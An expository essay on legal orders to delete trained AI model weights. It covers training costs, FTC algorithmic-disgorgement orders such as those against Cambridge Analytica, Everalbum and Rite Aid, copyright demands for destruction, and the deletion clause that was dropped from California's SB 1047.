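# Ordering the Deletion of an AI Model: Triggers, Proportionality and Enforcement

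## What deleting a model means

Model deletion is the permanent destruction, under a legal order, of a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights hold the model's abilities, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the remedy to 2019, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete the personal data it had gathered and whatever it had built from that data. FTC officials have called this algorithmic disgorgement. Other writers use the terms algorithmic destruction or model destruction, usually with the same meaning.

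Regulators have so far used deletion orders mainly against companies that misused data. A harder question is whether a government should be able to have a model destroyed, or only stopped, if it finds that the model threatens the public, for example because the model can guide an amateur through an attack on a power grid. The answer depends a good deal on what there is to destroy and what the developer still has afterwards.

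### What a trained model consists of

Developers start with a program that contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, set more or less at random. They then feed it training data, which for a language model is text. At each step the program predicts the next fragment of text, and a training algorithm measures the error and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions the numbers encode patterns in the data, and the program can write, translate or produce working code. Those final numbers are the weights. They are stored in ordinary computer files. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive.

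*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), a study of how copyright law applies from training data through to output, describes a model on its own as "an inert artifact" that only experts with substantial computing resources can use. The public gets to use a model when somebody deploys it by building it into a service such as ChatGPT. A company can therefore close the service and still keep the model's weights.

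An order to delete a model may achieve little if it covers the weights but overlooks the training data, the code that defines the model's structure and runs the training, checkpoints, and derivatives. Checkpoints are copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. A checkpoint from shortly before the end may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Derivatives are models made from another model. Developers routinely train a base model further for a special purpose, and as Lee and colleagues point out, the company that does this may not be the one that trained the original. Others compress a model so that it runs on cheaper machines.

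Someone who never had a model's weights can still make a derivative by training a new model on the original's answers. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, accused the Chinese company MiniMax of doing this with more than 13 million exchanges. If a court ordered Anthropic to destroy Claude's weights, whatever MiniMax's models had learned from those exchanges would survive.

### What it costs to make the weights

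A competent team can rewrite lost code and often collect lost data again, but without a copy of the weights, it can only get them back by paying for the computation a second time. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $490 million. The estimate multiplies some 246 million hours of work by Nvidia's H100 chips by a rental price of around $2 an hour. A second method, based on the wear on purchased chips plus the cost of electricity, gave the same figure. Both methods rely on rather vague public statements by xAI about the scale of the training, so the true cost could be quite different.

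Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that the cost of training frontier models had grown by a factor of two to three each year for eight years, and they expected the largest models to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Growth since then seems to have been at the slow end of that range. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, shows that the most expensive known training run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023. The highest cost has therefore about doubled each year, but it is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

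The run that produces the weights is only a small part of what a developer spends. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs for its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. At two Chinese companies, final runs took about 23% of this spending (MiniMax) and 12% (Z.ai). This wider spending has since risen steeply. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to reporting by The Information that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's total computing and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

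A deletion order destroys the product of the final training run, but not what the developer learned from the experiments, which cost several times as much. Denain and Wu remark that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. This must hold even more for the developer itself, which has the code, the data and the people who built the first model. So a government that deletes a dangerous model but leaves its developer free to train another only delays the developer and imposes something like a fine of a few hundred million dollars. To achieve more than that, it has to forbid retraining as well.

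Deletion is still expensive for the company that must delete its model. Wilf-Townsend notes that models are the most valuable assets some companies own, and the income lost while a replacement trains could exceed the cost of the training.

### The ladder of measures

Authorities have a range of measures short of deletion. These measures differ in what remains after the developer complies and in how easily someone can reverse them.

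| Measure | What the developer must do | What remains | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data deletion | Erase the data at issue | The trained model, with everything it learned from the data | The data is gone unless another copy exists; the model runs as before |
| Restricting a function | Block one ability or kind of output, or change a default setting | All the weights, and usually the blocked ability behind a filter | Yes, by removing the filter |
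| Suspending access | Close the service to some or all users for a time | The weights, and the developer's own use of them | Yes, at once |
| Shutdown | Stop running the model altogether | Weights, checkpoints and code, in storage | Yes, by loading the weights again |
| Withdrawal or recall | Stop supplying the model (withdrawal) or also take back copies already supplied (recall) | The developer's own copy; after a withdrawal, the customers' copies too | Yes, by resuming supply |
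| Model deletion | Destroy the weights, along with any checkpoints and derivatives that the order covers | Know-how, and any code and data outside the order | No; only a new training run can replace them |

Data deletion is hard to place on this ladder because it is permanent but leaves the model unchanged. LaLonde, in *Explaining model disgorgement*, compares a trained model to a baked cake, from which nobody can take the butter back out to spread on toast. An order to erase the training files is therefore easy to obey but doesn't change how the model behaves. An order to remove the data's effects from the model is harder to obey. The sure way to comply is to retrain from scratch without the data, and LaLonde observes that such an order can amount to destroying the model even without explicitly requiring it. Machine unlearning, a family of techniques for removing the influence of particular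 data, is an attempt to avoid that outcome.

Restrictions are the most flexible measure and probably the most likely to let prohibited outputs through. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), a framework for courts and state attorneys general dealing with harms from social media and chatbots, recommends bans on unsafe design features and safer default settings, and lists deletion and disgorgement in the same category of harm prevention. Lee and colleagues explain that a court can forbid all use of a model or only the unlawful outputs, which leaves the developer to build a filter that catches them. Their example of how this goes wrong is GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which offered to check its suggestions against public code in stretches of about 150 characters, so a copied passage of 149 characters would get through. Such a gap is a nuisance in a copyright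 case, but it could defeat the purpose of the order if the filter is meant to keep instructions for a weapon from the public.

Recall is an awkward fit for AI. A car maker that recalls a car takes it back or repairs it. Customers of an online AI service never have the model's weights, so "recalling" the model means suspending access or shutting it down. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer cannot make people return or delete their copies.

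Lee and colleagues write that where a court could already permanently forbid all use of a model, destroying it adds little "except for irreversibility". They regard deletion as exceptionally harsh. The developer could otherwise store the model until the law changed or the copyright owners agreed to a licence, and deletion also wastes all the computing used to create it.

This is right for copyright, where the worst a stored model can lead to is further infringement. For a dangerous model, irreversibility may be the main reason to order deletion. A ban on use works only as long as the developer obeys it and nobody else gets hold of the file. Thieves could take stored weights, an employee could leak them, and a new owner or a later government could decide to restart the model. Once the file no longer exists, nobody has to trust its keeper. Lee and colleagues recognize this difference between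 a ban and destruction when they describe destruction as taking further infringement out of the defendant's power.

But the same feature makes mistakes hard or impossible to undo. The finding of danger may turn out to be wrong, or somebody may discover a year later how to remove the dangerous ability and keep the rest. A stored model could then be restored the same day, while a deleted one could be recovered, if at all, only through a new training run. LaLonde notes that retraining can produce a model that behaves differently from the old one.

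Deletion is better than storage only if the expected harm from a stored copy is greater than the expected loss from destroying a model that turns out to be safe or repairable. That loss is at most roughly the price of retraining plus the benefits forgone in the meantime. Only harm that deletion would prevent counts, and that amount shrinks quickly if other copies are in circulation or a rival is about to release an equally capable model.

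### Deleting a model for its data or for its use

Danger is often not the reason for acting, although the comparison between storage and deletion assumes it is. Christina Lee, a law scholar at George Washington University (and not the Lee of the copyright study), argues that the FTC's practice combines "two distinct remedies that happen to share the same mechanics" under one name. Margot Kaminski quotes this conclusion in her September 2025 Jotwell review of Lee's article.

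Data-based deletion addresses how a developer made the model. It rests on disgorgement, the rule that wrongdoers must give up what they gained from the wrong, so it requires both a wrong and a gain. Use-based deletion addresses what the model does, or threatens to do, once people use it. It rests on consumer protection and works much like a product recall, which requires showing that the product has "a pattern of hazardous defect" but not that the maker did anything wrong. Christina Lee places the shift to use-based deletion in the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. As Frazier and Lee (2026) describe it in *Scaling Laws*, the complaint was about the unfair use of facial recognition, not the unlawful collection of data.

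Two invented cases show how much the grounds for deletion differ. In the first, a company licenses every text it trains on and breaks no law, but the finished model can break into hospital computer systems faster than the hospitals can repair them. Data-based deletion does not apply, because the company used no unlawful data and gained nothing from wrongdoing, so any order would have to be use-based.

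Even a use-based order is hard to justify under recall law, which developed around defects that recur in normal operation or foreseeable use. If the company discovers the ability in its own tests and no hospital has yet been attacked, there is no such pattern, only a prediction. The purpose of a recall is also to get a hazard off the market, and a shutdown does that. Christina Lee describes recalls as escalating from warning labels and small repairs to refunds and an end to production, in order to protect consumers without losing a useful product too soon. Her reasoning can justify taking the model out of service, but to justify destroying it, a government must also argue that nobody can keep the weights safe. Lee accepts that deletion on recall grounds may be right when the potential harm is great, but she thinks that in many cases it will not be, partly because innocent companies may have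 built their own products on the same model.

In the second case, a small firm makes an app that identifies birds from photographs. It trained the model on ten million pictures and took two thousand of them from private accounts without permission. The app is good at recognising birds, never reproduces anyone's picture and endangers nobody. A use-based order would have no basis, yet under the FTC's usual wording, which covers anything that originated "in whole or in part" from unlawful data, the firm would have to delete the entire model. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. He objects that disgorgement has traditionally required a causal link between the wrong and the gain, and that the two thousand pictures, 0.02% of the total, probably added almost nothing to the model's value.

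Storing the bird model would be safe and would leave room for a settlement, because the firm could find the photographers, pay them and restart the model with their consent. Deletion rules that out. Irreversibility prevents anyone from gaining access to the hospital model later, but for the bird model it can only serve as a penalty, and a fine would be easier to fit to the size of the wrong.

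## Deletion orders for unlawfully used data

The bird app is invented, but real companies have had to follow orders with the same wording. Between 2019 and January 2025, the FTC required model deletion in at least ten orders. Almost all the companies agreed to the terms, so the remedy became routine before any judge had to decide whether the agency could impose it on a company that contested it.

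### The first three orders

Deletion orders of this kind began with a case about a personality quiz. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, adapted a Facebook app for Cambridge Analytica. The project offered Americans a few dollars to answer survey questions and share their profile data. Half of them refused at first, so the team added a promise that the app would not download names or other identifying details. The app collected users' Facebook IDs anyway, along with data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. In *Opinion of the Commission*, FTC commissioner Noah Phillips explains that Kogan used data from the roughly 260,000 people who took the survey to train an algorithm that could predict personality from Facebook "likes" alone. Kogan then scored their friends, who had not taken the survey, and Cambridge Analytica matched the scores to voter records.

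Cambridge Analytica had wanted the algorithm and its scores from the start, and an order to erase only the Facebook data would have let it keep both. The FTC's *Final Order*, issued in November 2019, therefore covered the data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that came from it. The company had ten days from the order's effective date to destroy this material and thirty days to confirm the destruction in writing, under penalty of perjury. It also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data. It could keep only what a government agency or a legal duty required it to keep. The FTC had reason to demand a sworn confirmation because Kogan and an affiliate of the company had already assured Facebook that they had deleted the data, yet others still had copies.

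Nobody contested this first order. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the complaint. Its trustee suggested small changes to the order but did not object to the motion for it. As Phillips explains, the Commission treated the facts as undisputed and decided the case by default. Kogan and the company's chief executive, Alexander Nix, settled in July 2019, and their settlements also required them to destroy algorithms made from the data.

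Everalbum, the next company, was still in business and ran a photo-storage app called Ever. It used customers' pictures to train face recognition. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled customers about whether they could opt out, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts after leading them to think the photos would be deleted. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, the company had thirty days to destroy the photos and videos of people who had asked to close their accounts. It had ninety days to destroy any face embeddings (strings of numbers that describe a face) made without consent, along with any "affected work product", meaning models or algorithms developed even partly from users' biometric information. Each of the three deletions required its own sworn statement. Everalbum could keep evidence for pending litigation,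 but it had to describe what it was keeping and name the legal obligation that required it.

Everalbum paid no damages or civil penalty, as Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty* pointed out at the time, so deletion was the main consequence of the case, and it may have done the company little harm. In a compliance report a year later, the company, by then renamed Paravision, told the FTC that it had filed its sworn statements on time. It had closed the Ever app in September 2020, before the order, and was selling face recognition to businesses and governments. It described this technology as among the highest ranked in the world and said it was trained on pictures from public datasets, consenting employees and outside suppliers, with none from Ever's users. The FTC had mainly the company's word for this, but if it is true, the company could keep selling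 face recognition after deleting the models covered by the order.

In the third case, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-loss app for children as young as eight and collected their health information without the parental consent that the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires. The March 2022 order in *United States v. Kurbo* gave the companies ninety days to destroy any models or algorithms developed from the children's data, and again required a sworn statement. Because COPPA allows fines, they also paid $1.5 million. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc* that the order made them delete the data and "destroy any algorithms derived from it".

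### "In whole or in part"

All three orders cover work product made from the unlawful data "in whole or in part", the phrase behind Wilf-Townsend's label "no bad bytes". The words "in part" mattered in Everalbum. According to the FTC's *Everalbum complaint*, the company took millions of faces from its users' photos and combined them with faces from public datasets to make four new training sets. Nobody alleged that the public pictures were unlawful, but the models still had to be deleted. Wilf-Townsend thinks the result was defensible, since any competitor could have obtained the public pictures and most of the commercial value probably came from the users' photos.

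The mismatch seen in the bird app is far greater with a large language model. Wilf-Townsend compares the reported size of GPT-4's training data, 13 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), with the complete works of Shakespeare, which come to about 1.18 million tokens, or one part in eleven million. If training on Shakespeare had been unlawful, an order in the FTC's usual terms would require OpenAI to destroy GPT-4, including its ability to write software and translate. Wilf-Townsend considers this grossly disproportionate.

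The breadth is useful in practice because the FTC has to show only that the data went into the model, not what the data contributed, which is a hard technical question. Wilf-Townsend would have courts ask how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data. Kaminski, in her Jotwell review, replies that this test would bring back the valuation disputes that deletion was supposed to avoid. Read literally, the phrase may also cover derivatives, because a model trained on the answers of a model built with unlawful data originates partly from that data.

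Later orders changed this wording. In 2023 the FTC charged the camera maker Ring with mishandling customers' video recordings, and the resulting order required Ring to delete models developed from staff review and annotation of those recordings, "unless such deletion is technically infeasible". That exception could matter a great deal if a company has used the data to train a model that its other products depend on. The 2024 order against Avast, a software company that sold browsing histories after claiming that its products would block tracking, covers models "based on" the data and leaves out "in whole or in part". It may therefore cover fewer models, since a model trained mainly on other data does not seem to be "based on" Avast's, but nobody appears to have litigated the point.

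### Rite Aid

Christina Lee treats the Rite Aid case as the turning point towards use-based deletion. The FTC charged the pharmacy chain with using a biased face-recognition system that misidentified customers as criminals. The reason for deletion was now how the system was used, but the February 2024 order kept nearly the same wording as orders in earlier data cases. Rite Aid had to delete the customer photos and videos used in the programme and, in the order's words as quoted by Wilf-Townsend, "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". It also had to tell third parties that had received the images to delete any models they had trained on them.

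An order in these terms can miss the model that caused the harm. A shop's face-recognition system compares a face on camera with stored pictures of people the shop is looking for. The model that makes the comparison may have been trained on other faces, long before the shop installed it. If so, the model does not derive from the shop's pictures and the order does not cover it, even though it made the false matches. The order would still require the deletion of a model that a supplier later trained on the shop's images, even if that model had never misidentified anybody.

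The gap may not have mattered much to Rite Aid's customers, who needed the shops to stop using the system on them. It would matter for the hospital-hacking model in the earlier example, which was not built on unlawful data and so would not be covered by an order based on such data. A regulator that wants to destroy a model for what it does has to identify the model by its abilities or by name, and find a legal basis for destroying it.

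### From routine remedy to "extreme" measure

By 2023 the deletion clause had become standard, though the FTC did not always use it. It appeared in orders against Edmodo, an educational technology company charged under COPPA, and the data brokers X-Mode (2024), Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla (both January 2025). But when the FTC charged Amazon in 2023 with unlawfully keeping children's Alexa recordings and using them to train voice recognition, it let Amazon keep its existing models and restricted only future training. It also left the clause out of its January 2025 case against the game company Cognosphere.

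The agency has pulled back further under its current leadership. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas over a 2014 transfer of user photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company. The law firm Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) describes this as the first privacy action under section 5 of the FTC Act since Andrew Ferguson became chair. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids the companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data and requires records and compliance reports, but it does not require anyone to delete photos or models. On the day of the settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. He added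 that all options remained available, but that a remedy had to solve the problem.

Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted some three million OKCupid user photos, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Nine days later, it told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. The company didn't answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

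The OkCupid case also exposes a weakness in deletion orders that Christina Lee had identified. Several companies may be involved in turning data into a model, and the one that broke the law may not have the model. OkCupid broke its promise to users, but Clarifai had the models, so ordering OkCupid to delete its own models would have achieved nothing. The FTC could have used the Rite Aid clause to make OkCupid instruct Clarifai to delete its models, but this would have depended on Clarifai's cooperation unless the FTC could bind Clarifai directly.

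A second case from this period did not involve deletion, but it shows why a change of policy matters more for deletion orders than for most remedies. Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, had agreed to an FTC order not to offer a service for generating customer reviews. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC later set the order aside because it now thought that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law and that keeping the order would burden AI innovation. Rytr could then sell the service again. If the order had instead required Rytr to destroy its model, the FTC could have withdrawn the order but could not have restored the model.

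### The FTC's authority

No statute expressly gives the FTC the power to order a model deleted. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices but specifies little about remedies. Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, the remedy's most prominent defender inside the agency, based it on the agency's power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". Goland (2024), in *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, notes that before 2019 the commissioners used the same broad authority but let companies keep algorithms that got much of their value from unlawful data. In 2022 the FTC invited comments on writing the remedy into a regulation, but three years later Wilf-Townsend found no such regulation.

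The FTC can act through its own proceedings, as it did against Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum, or ask a federal court for a permanent injunction under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. The court weighs each side's interests and the public interest. Private plaintiffs usually have to show an injury that money cannot repair, but the FTC does not. Wilf-Townsend calls the court's decision essentially a policy judgment, since the law hardly limits it.

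The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* complicates the use of section 13(b). The Court held that the section does not let the agency recover money for past wrongs, whether to repay victims or to strip a wrongdoer of profits. Wilf-Townsend argues that model deletion remains available despite its misleading name, "algorithmic disgorgement", which suggests a remedy the Court ruled out. Deletion transfers no money and stops the company from using the model in future, and *AMG* expressly left forward-looking injunctions alone.

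This is probably right, but it limits how the FTC can defend an order. If the agency argues that the company must give up what it gained by deception, the company can reply that *AMG* forbids this in federal court. It is safer to argue that keeping the model would do further harm. That is easy to show for a model that reveals private facts about the people in its training data, but much harder for the harmless bird app. The FTC's best defence of its authority would therefore not cover every model that the usual wording of its orders could reach.

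Kaminski partly attributes the remedy's spread to *AMG*. She observes that the FTC stepped up its use of deletion just as it lost monetary remedies, and suggests that commissioners Slaughter and Rohit Chopra may have been building a replacement. The OkCupid settlement fits this explanation. According to Reuters, the FTC had no authority to impose penalties for the violations it alleged, and with deletion out of favour, it obtained only a promise of better conduct.

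When Wilf-Townsend's article appeared in 2025, no court had ruled on model deletion. Settlements make a ruling unlikely, because a company that signs one gives up the right to challenge it. Everalbum waived judicial review without admitting or denying the allegations, and OkCupid and Match did much the same in 2026. A judge may sign an agreed order, as in the Kurbo and Rite Aid cases, but that does not settle whether the agency could have won the same terms if the company had contested them. The orders show what companies will accept but are weak evidence of what the law allows.

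### Copyright and the demand to destroy GPT

Copyright owners have a stronger legal basis for seeking deletion because their statute mentions destruction. Under section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act, a court "may order the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of articles that can be used to reproduce them. Congress had in mind articles such as printing plates and film negatives. In December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI and asked the court to use this provision to order the destruction of "all GPT or other LLM models and training sets that incorporate Times ...". The law professor Pamela Samuelson counted similar demands in four of the sixteen copyright complaints against generative AI companies by early 2024.

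To succeed, a plaintiff would first have to establish that the statute covers the model, most directly by showing that the model can reproduce the plaintiff's work. Researchers at Google extracted more than 10,000 passages of training data, word for word, from ChatGPT, so at least some models can serve as a means of making copies. Even then, the order is discretionary because the statute uses the word "may", and courts apply the usual four-part test for injunctions. The plaintiff must have suffered an irreparable injury that damages cannot remedy, and the balance of hardships and the public interest must favour the order. OpenAI would presumably answer that money can compensate a newspaper and that millions of users depend on the models.

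Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that the weights are themselves an infringing copy. Under US law, a copy is a stable medium holding a work that people can perceive, either directly or with a machine. Weights are stable files, and specialists can sometimes extract the training text from them. The paper cites *Micro Star v. FormGen*, a 1998 ruling in which an appeals court held that files of numbers infringed copyright because a machine could use them to recreate protected material. On this view, a developer could not save its model by filtering the output, because the text would remain in the weights, and a court could order destruction even if no ordinary user ever saw a copied sentence.

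The argument works for text that someone can recover from the weights, but a model may learn only general patterns from most of its training articles, so it does not necessarily contain a copy of each one. Utsunomiya and colleagues would reply that the developer infringed copyright when it copied the articles for training, whatever the weights now contain, but that premise is disputed. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on the authors' books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The paper cites the case for the ruling on pirated copies without discussing the ruling on training.

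If the library was unlawful but the training was lawful, there is good reason to destroy the library and hardly any to destroy the model. In the settlement that followed, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but it was not required to delete any model. This suggests that copyright owners may settle for money even when a statute lets them ask for a model's destruction. The demand is still useful to them, because a company that faces even a small chance of losing its main product will pay more to settle.

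### Whether the threat of deletion deters

Supporters of deletion mainly wanted to deter companies that had not yet broken the law. Chopra argued for it in 2019, when the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube. He dissented because the penalty would not reverse the increase in value of an algorithm trained on that data. Slaughter wrote that "when companies collect data illegally, they should not be able to profit" from the data or the algorithms, and that the message to companies should be "Not worth it". Tiffany Li, a law professor, uses the term "algorithmic shadow" for what training leaves behind after the data is erased, and has proposed giving individuals a legal right to have models deleted. Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters, in a 2024 article that Wilf-Townsend quotes, add that the risk of losing a model gives a company a reason to track where its data comes from.

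Utsunomiya and colleagues give the fullest economic argument for ordering a model's deletion. If the worst penalty is an order to delete the data, a company does best to take the data, train the model and delete the files if caught. It keeps the trained model and saves the price of a licence. A fine helps only if it exceeds that price, and regulators find it hard to set the right amount when they cannot put a price on the harm or the gain. They don't need to make that calculation if they order the company to delete the model itself.

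Suppose a licence for the data costs $10 million and losing the finished model would cost the company $200 million. Taking the data without a licence then costs more on average than buying one if the chance of a deletion order is more than one in twenty. If losing the model would cost only $20 million, the chance has to be more than one in two. The threat of deletion is therefore strongest against companies with expensive models, however little unlawful data they used, and weakest against those with a cheap model built entirely on stolen data, which is roughly the opposite of what a sensible deterrent would do.

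Delay also weakens the threat of deletion. Clarifai received the OkCupid photos in 2014 and reported deleting the models in 2026. By then, a face-recognition model from 2014 would have had little commercial value, and the company had been free to profit for twelve years from whatever it built with the photos. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that a remedy must extend to the model, drawing on trade-secret law, where courts can issue injunctions to cancel the head start that a company gained by cheating. But if Paravision's account is accurate, a company can delete its models and still be among the leaders a year later, with its staff, customers and experience intact. Taking away a head start would probably require banning the company from selling a replacement for some period, which the Everalbum order does not do.

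The threat of deletion has also not been very credible for the companies with the most to lose. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion and Google paid a fine over YouTube, but neither had to delete a model. Amazon kept its Alexa models in 2023. None of the FTC deletion orders that Wilf-Townsend lists concerned a general-purpose language model. A developer deciding today whether to license a large collection of books has more reason to worry about a $1.5 billion settlement than about having to delete its model.

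## California's proposal to delete models that threaten public safety

The FTC's deletion orders were not directed at developers of large language models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a California bill aimed mainly at those developers, SB 1047, in February 2024. For several months, its text would have let a court order a model destroyed because it endangered the public. The bill remains the main attempt to write use-based deletion into a safety statute. Legislators seem to have removed the reference to deletion in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

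The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models". These were models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) at a cost of more than $100 million, plus some models made by training a covered model further. Developers had to protect the weights from theft, build the ability to shut a model down, and assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The law firm Foley (2024) noted that no model was yet large enough to be covered. Google's Gemini Ultra, which had used the most computing power at the time, had reached about half the computing threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released a year later,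 cost nearly five times the $100 million minimum.

### The deletion clause in spring 2024

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on April 2, describes the clause as it stood on March 20. California's attorney general could sue for "preventive relief" if they had reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the act. This relief ranged from a temporary injunction to "deletion of the covered model and the weights utilized in that model". The court could also order a full shutdown or award damages to the people affected. According to the committee, these remedies were available only in response to "harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety".

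The clause required both wrongdoing, as disgorgement does, and danger, as a recall does, two tests that Christina Lee keeps separate. It would not have allowed the deletion of a dangerous model if the company had met all its duties, or of a model that threatened nobody even if the company had broken the rules. The bill would not have covered the bird app from the earlier example, which was far too small.

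The attorney general could not delete anything without a judge's order. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would review developers' annual certifications, advise the attorney general on possible violations, and help the governor decide which AI incidents might justify a state of emergency. The division would have no power of its own to stop or destroy a model.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, describes the same remedy with the same condition. Under the bill's earlier text, a developer could have copied a model onto different machines and claimed that the copy was a "derivative", which the bill exempted from most of its requirements. The committee's amendments closed this loophole by making developers responsible for "covered model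 derivatives" too, including unmodified copies. But the deletion remedy, as the committee summarised it, still mentioned only the covered model and its weights. A judge would probably have read "the weights" to include identical copies, but it is less clear that an order could have covered a version the developer had trained further, or a checkpoint from a week before the end of training.

### How deletion dropped out of the bill

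Wiener agreed in June to rework the enforcement provisions with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. The committee passed the bill on July 2, and the amended text followed the next day. According to Foley's summary, the July text let a court order a developer to modify a covered model, shut it down fully or delete it, and award damages and any other relief the court thought appropriate. The summary does not mention harm or imminent risk as a condition for any of these orders. If the summary is complete, the July text made deletion easier to obtain than the spring text did, because the attorney general had to prove only a violation.

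The legislative history on LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service, lists two later amendments, on August 19 and August 22. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the final text by 30 to 9 the next day. That text does not mention deletion, so if Foley described the July version correctly, one of the August amendments removed it. The August 19 amendment seems more likely, because it made the changes agreed in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The blogger Zvi writes in *Guide to SB 1047* that Anthropic was behind many of that committee's changes, which followed a letter offering to support the bill if legislators amended it. This does not establish that Anthropic asked them to remove deletion.

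The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog complained that the August changes stopped the attorney general from suing for negligence before a catastrophe. This is largely true of financial penalties. In the final text, the main civil penalty required a violation that had caused death, bodily harm, damage to property or theft, or that amounted to "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". In the spring version, the same phrase had limited when deletion could be ordered. For an injunction, however, the attorney general had to show only a violation of the act.

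This division makes sense for an order to stop, because a judge should be able to halt a release before anyone gets hurt and can lift the order if the fear proves unfounded. It makes much less sense for deletion. The proposal capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and the fine for a later one at 30%. For a model as expensive as Grok 4, the limits would have been about $49 million and $147 million. Deleting the weights would have cost the developer the whole $490 million, plus lost sales. If deletion had stayed on the list of injunctions, a court could have ordered it on weaker grounds than it needed to impose a fine of a tenth of that amount. That would have been a good reason to remove deletion from the list, though it may not have been the actual reason.

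An attorney general might still have sought deletion under the final text, which allowed "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". The FTC obtained its deletion orders under statutory language that was no more specific. The July list also only gave examples, so removing deletion from it did not necessarily remove the power to order it. A developer would have replied that legislators had included deletion in the bill and then removed it, and that a court should not read it back into general words. The developer's argument seems stronger the more drastic the order is, because a judge asked to order the destruction of property worth hundreds of millions of dollars would want clear authority from the legislature and would also have to consider constitutional limits.

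### A dangerous model that has harmed nobody

To see what these changes meant in practice, suppose the hospital-hacking model from the first section is large enough to count as a covered model, and its developer discovers the hacking ability in tests after training, before any attack on a hospital.

The test result would first have had to concern a critical harm, which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. A model that could disable only one clinic's booking system would not have qualified. The final text also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as published descriptions of old software flaws. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the $500 million threshold was remarkably high and would be very hard to assess in preliminary testing. A test can show that a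 model can break into a copy of a hospital's network, but the cost of a real attack depends on how many hospitals use the same software and how quickly they recover.

A company might instead keep the model on its own machines and only test it. The March text required developers to decide whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities. A company that ruled them out in good faith but was wrong still complied with the act if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. A company that had never ruled them out could also continue if it had the required safeguards and had not begun training despite an unreasonable risk. In either case, the attorney general would have had no violation to sue over, and the company could have kept the weights.

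The final text had the same result for a different reason. It prohibited a developer from using a model or making it available if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with exceptions for training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. It did not prohibit storage, so the company could keep the hospital model indefinitely and continue studying it. But it could not use the model to write the company's own software, because that would not have been evaluation. Foley had criticised the July text for being unclear about models that companies used only in-house, and the final wording resolved that ambiguity.

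The answer changes if the company sells access to the model despite the test result. That violates every version of the bill, provided that the risk is unreasonable after taking the company's safeguards into account. Under the spring text, the attorney general would then have had to show an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Neither the June draft nor the final text defined "imminent". The company could argue that nobody was known to be planning an attack. The attorney general could answer that the risk began when strangers gained access to the model, and that hospitals would get no warning before the first attack. "Imminent" might also describe only "risk", in which case any threat to public safety would be enough.

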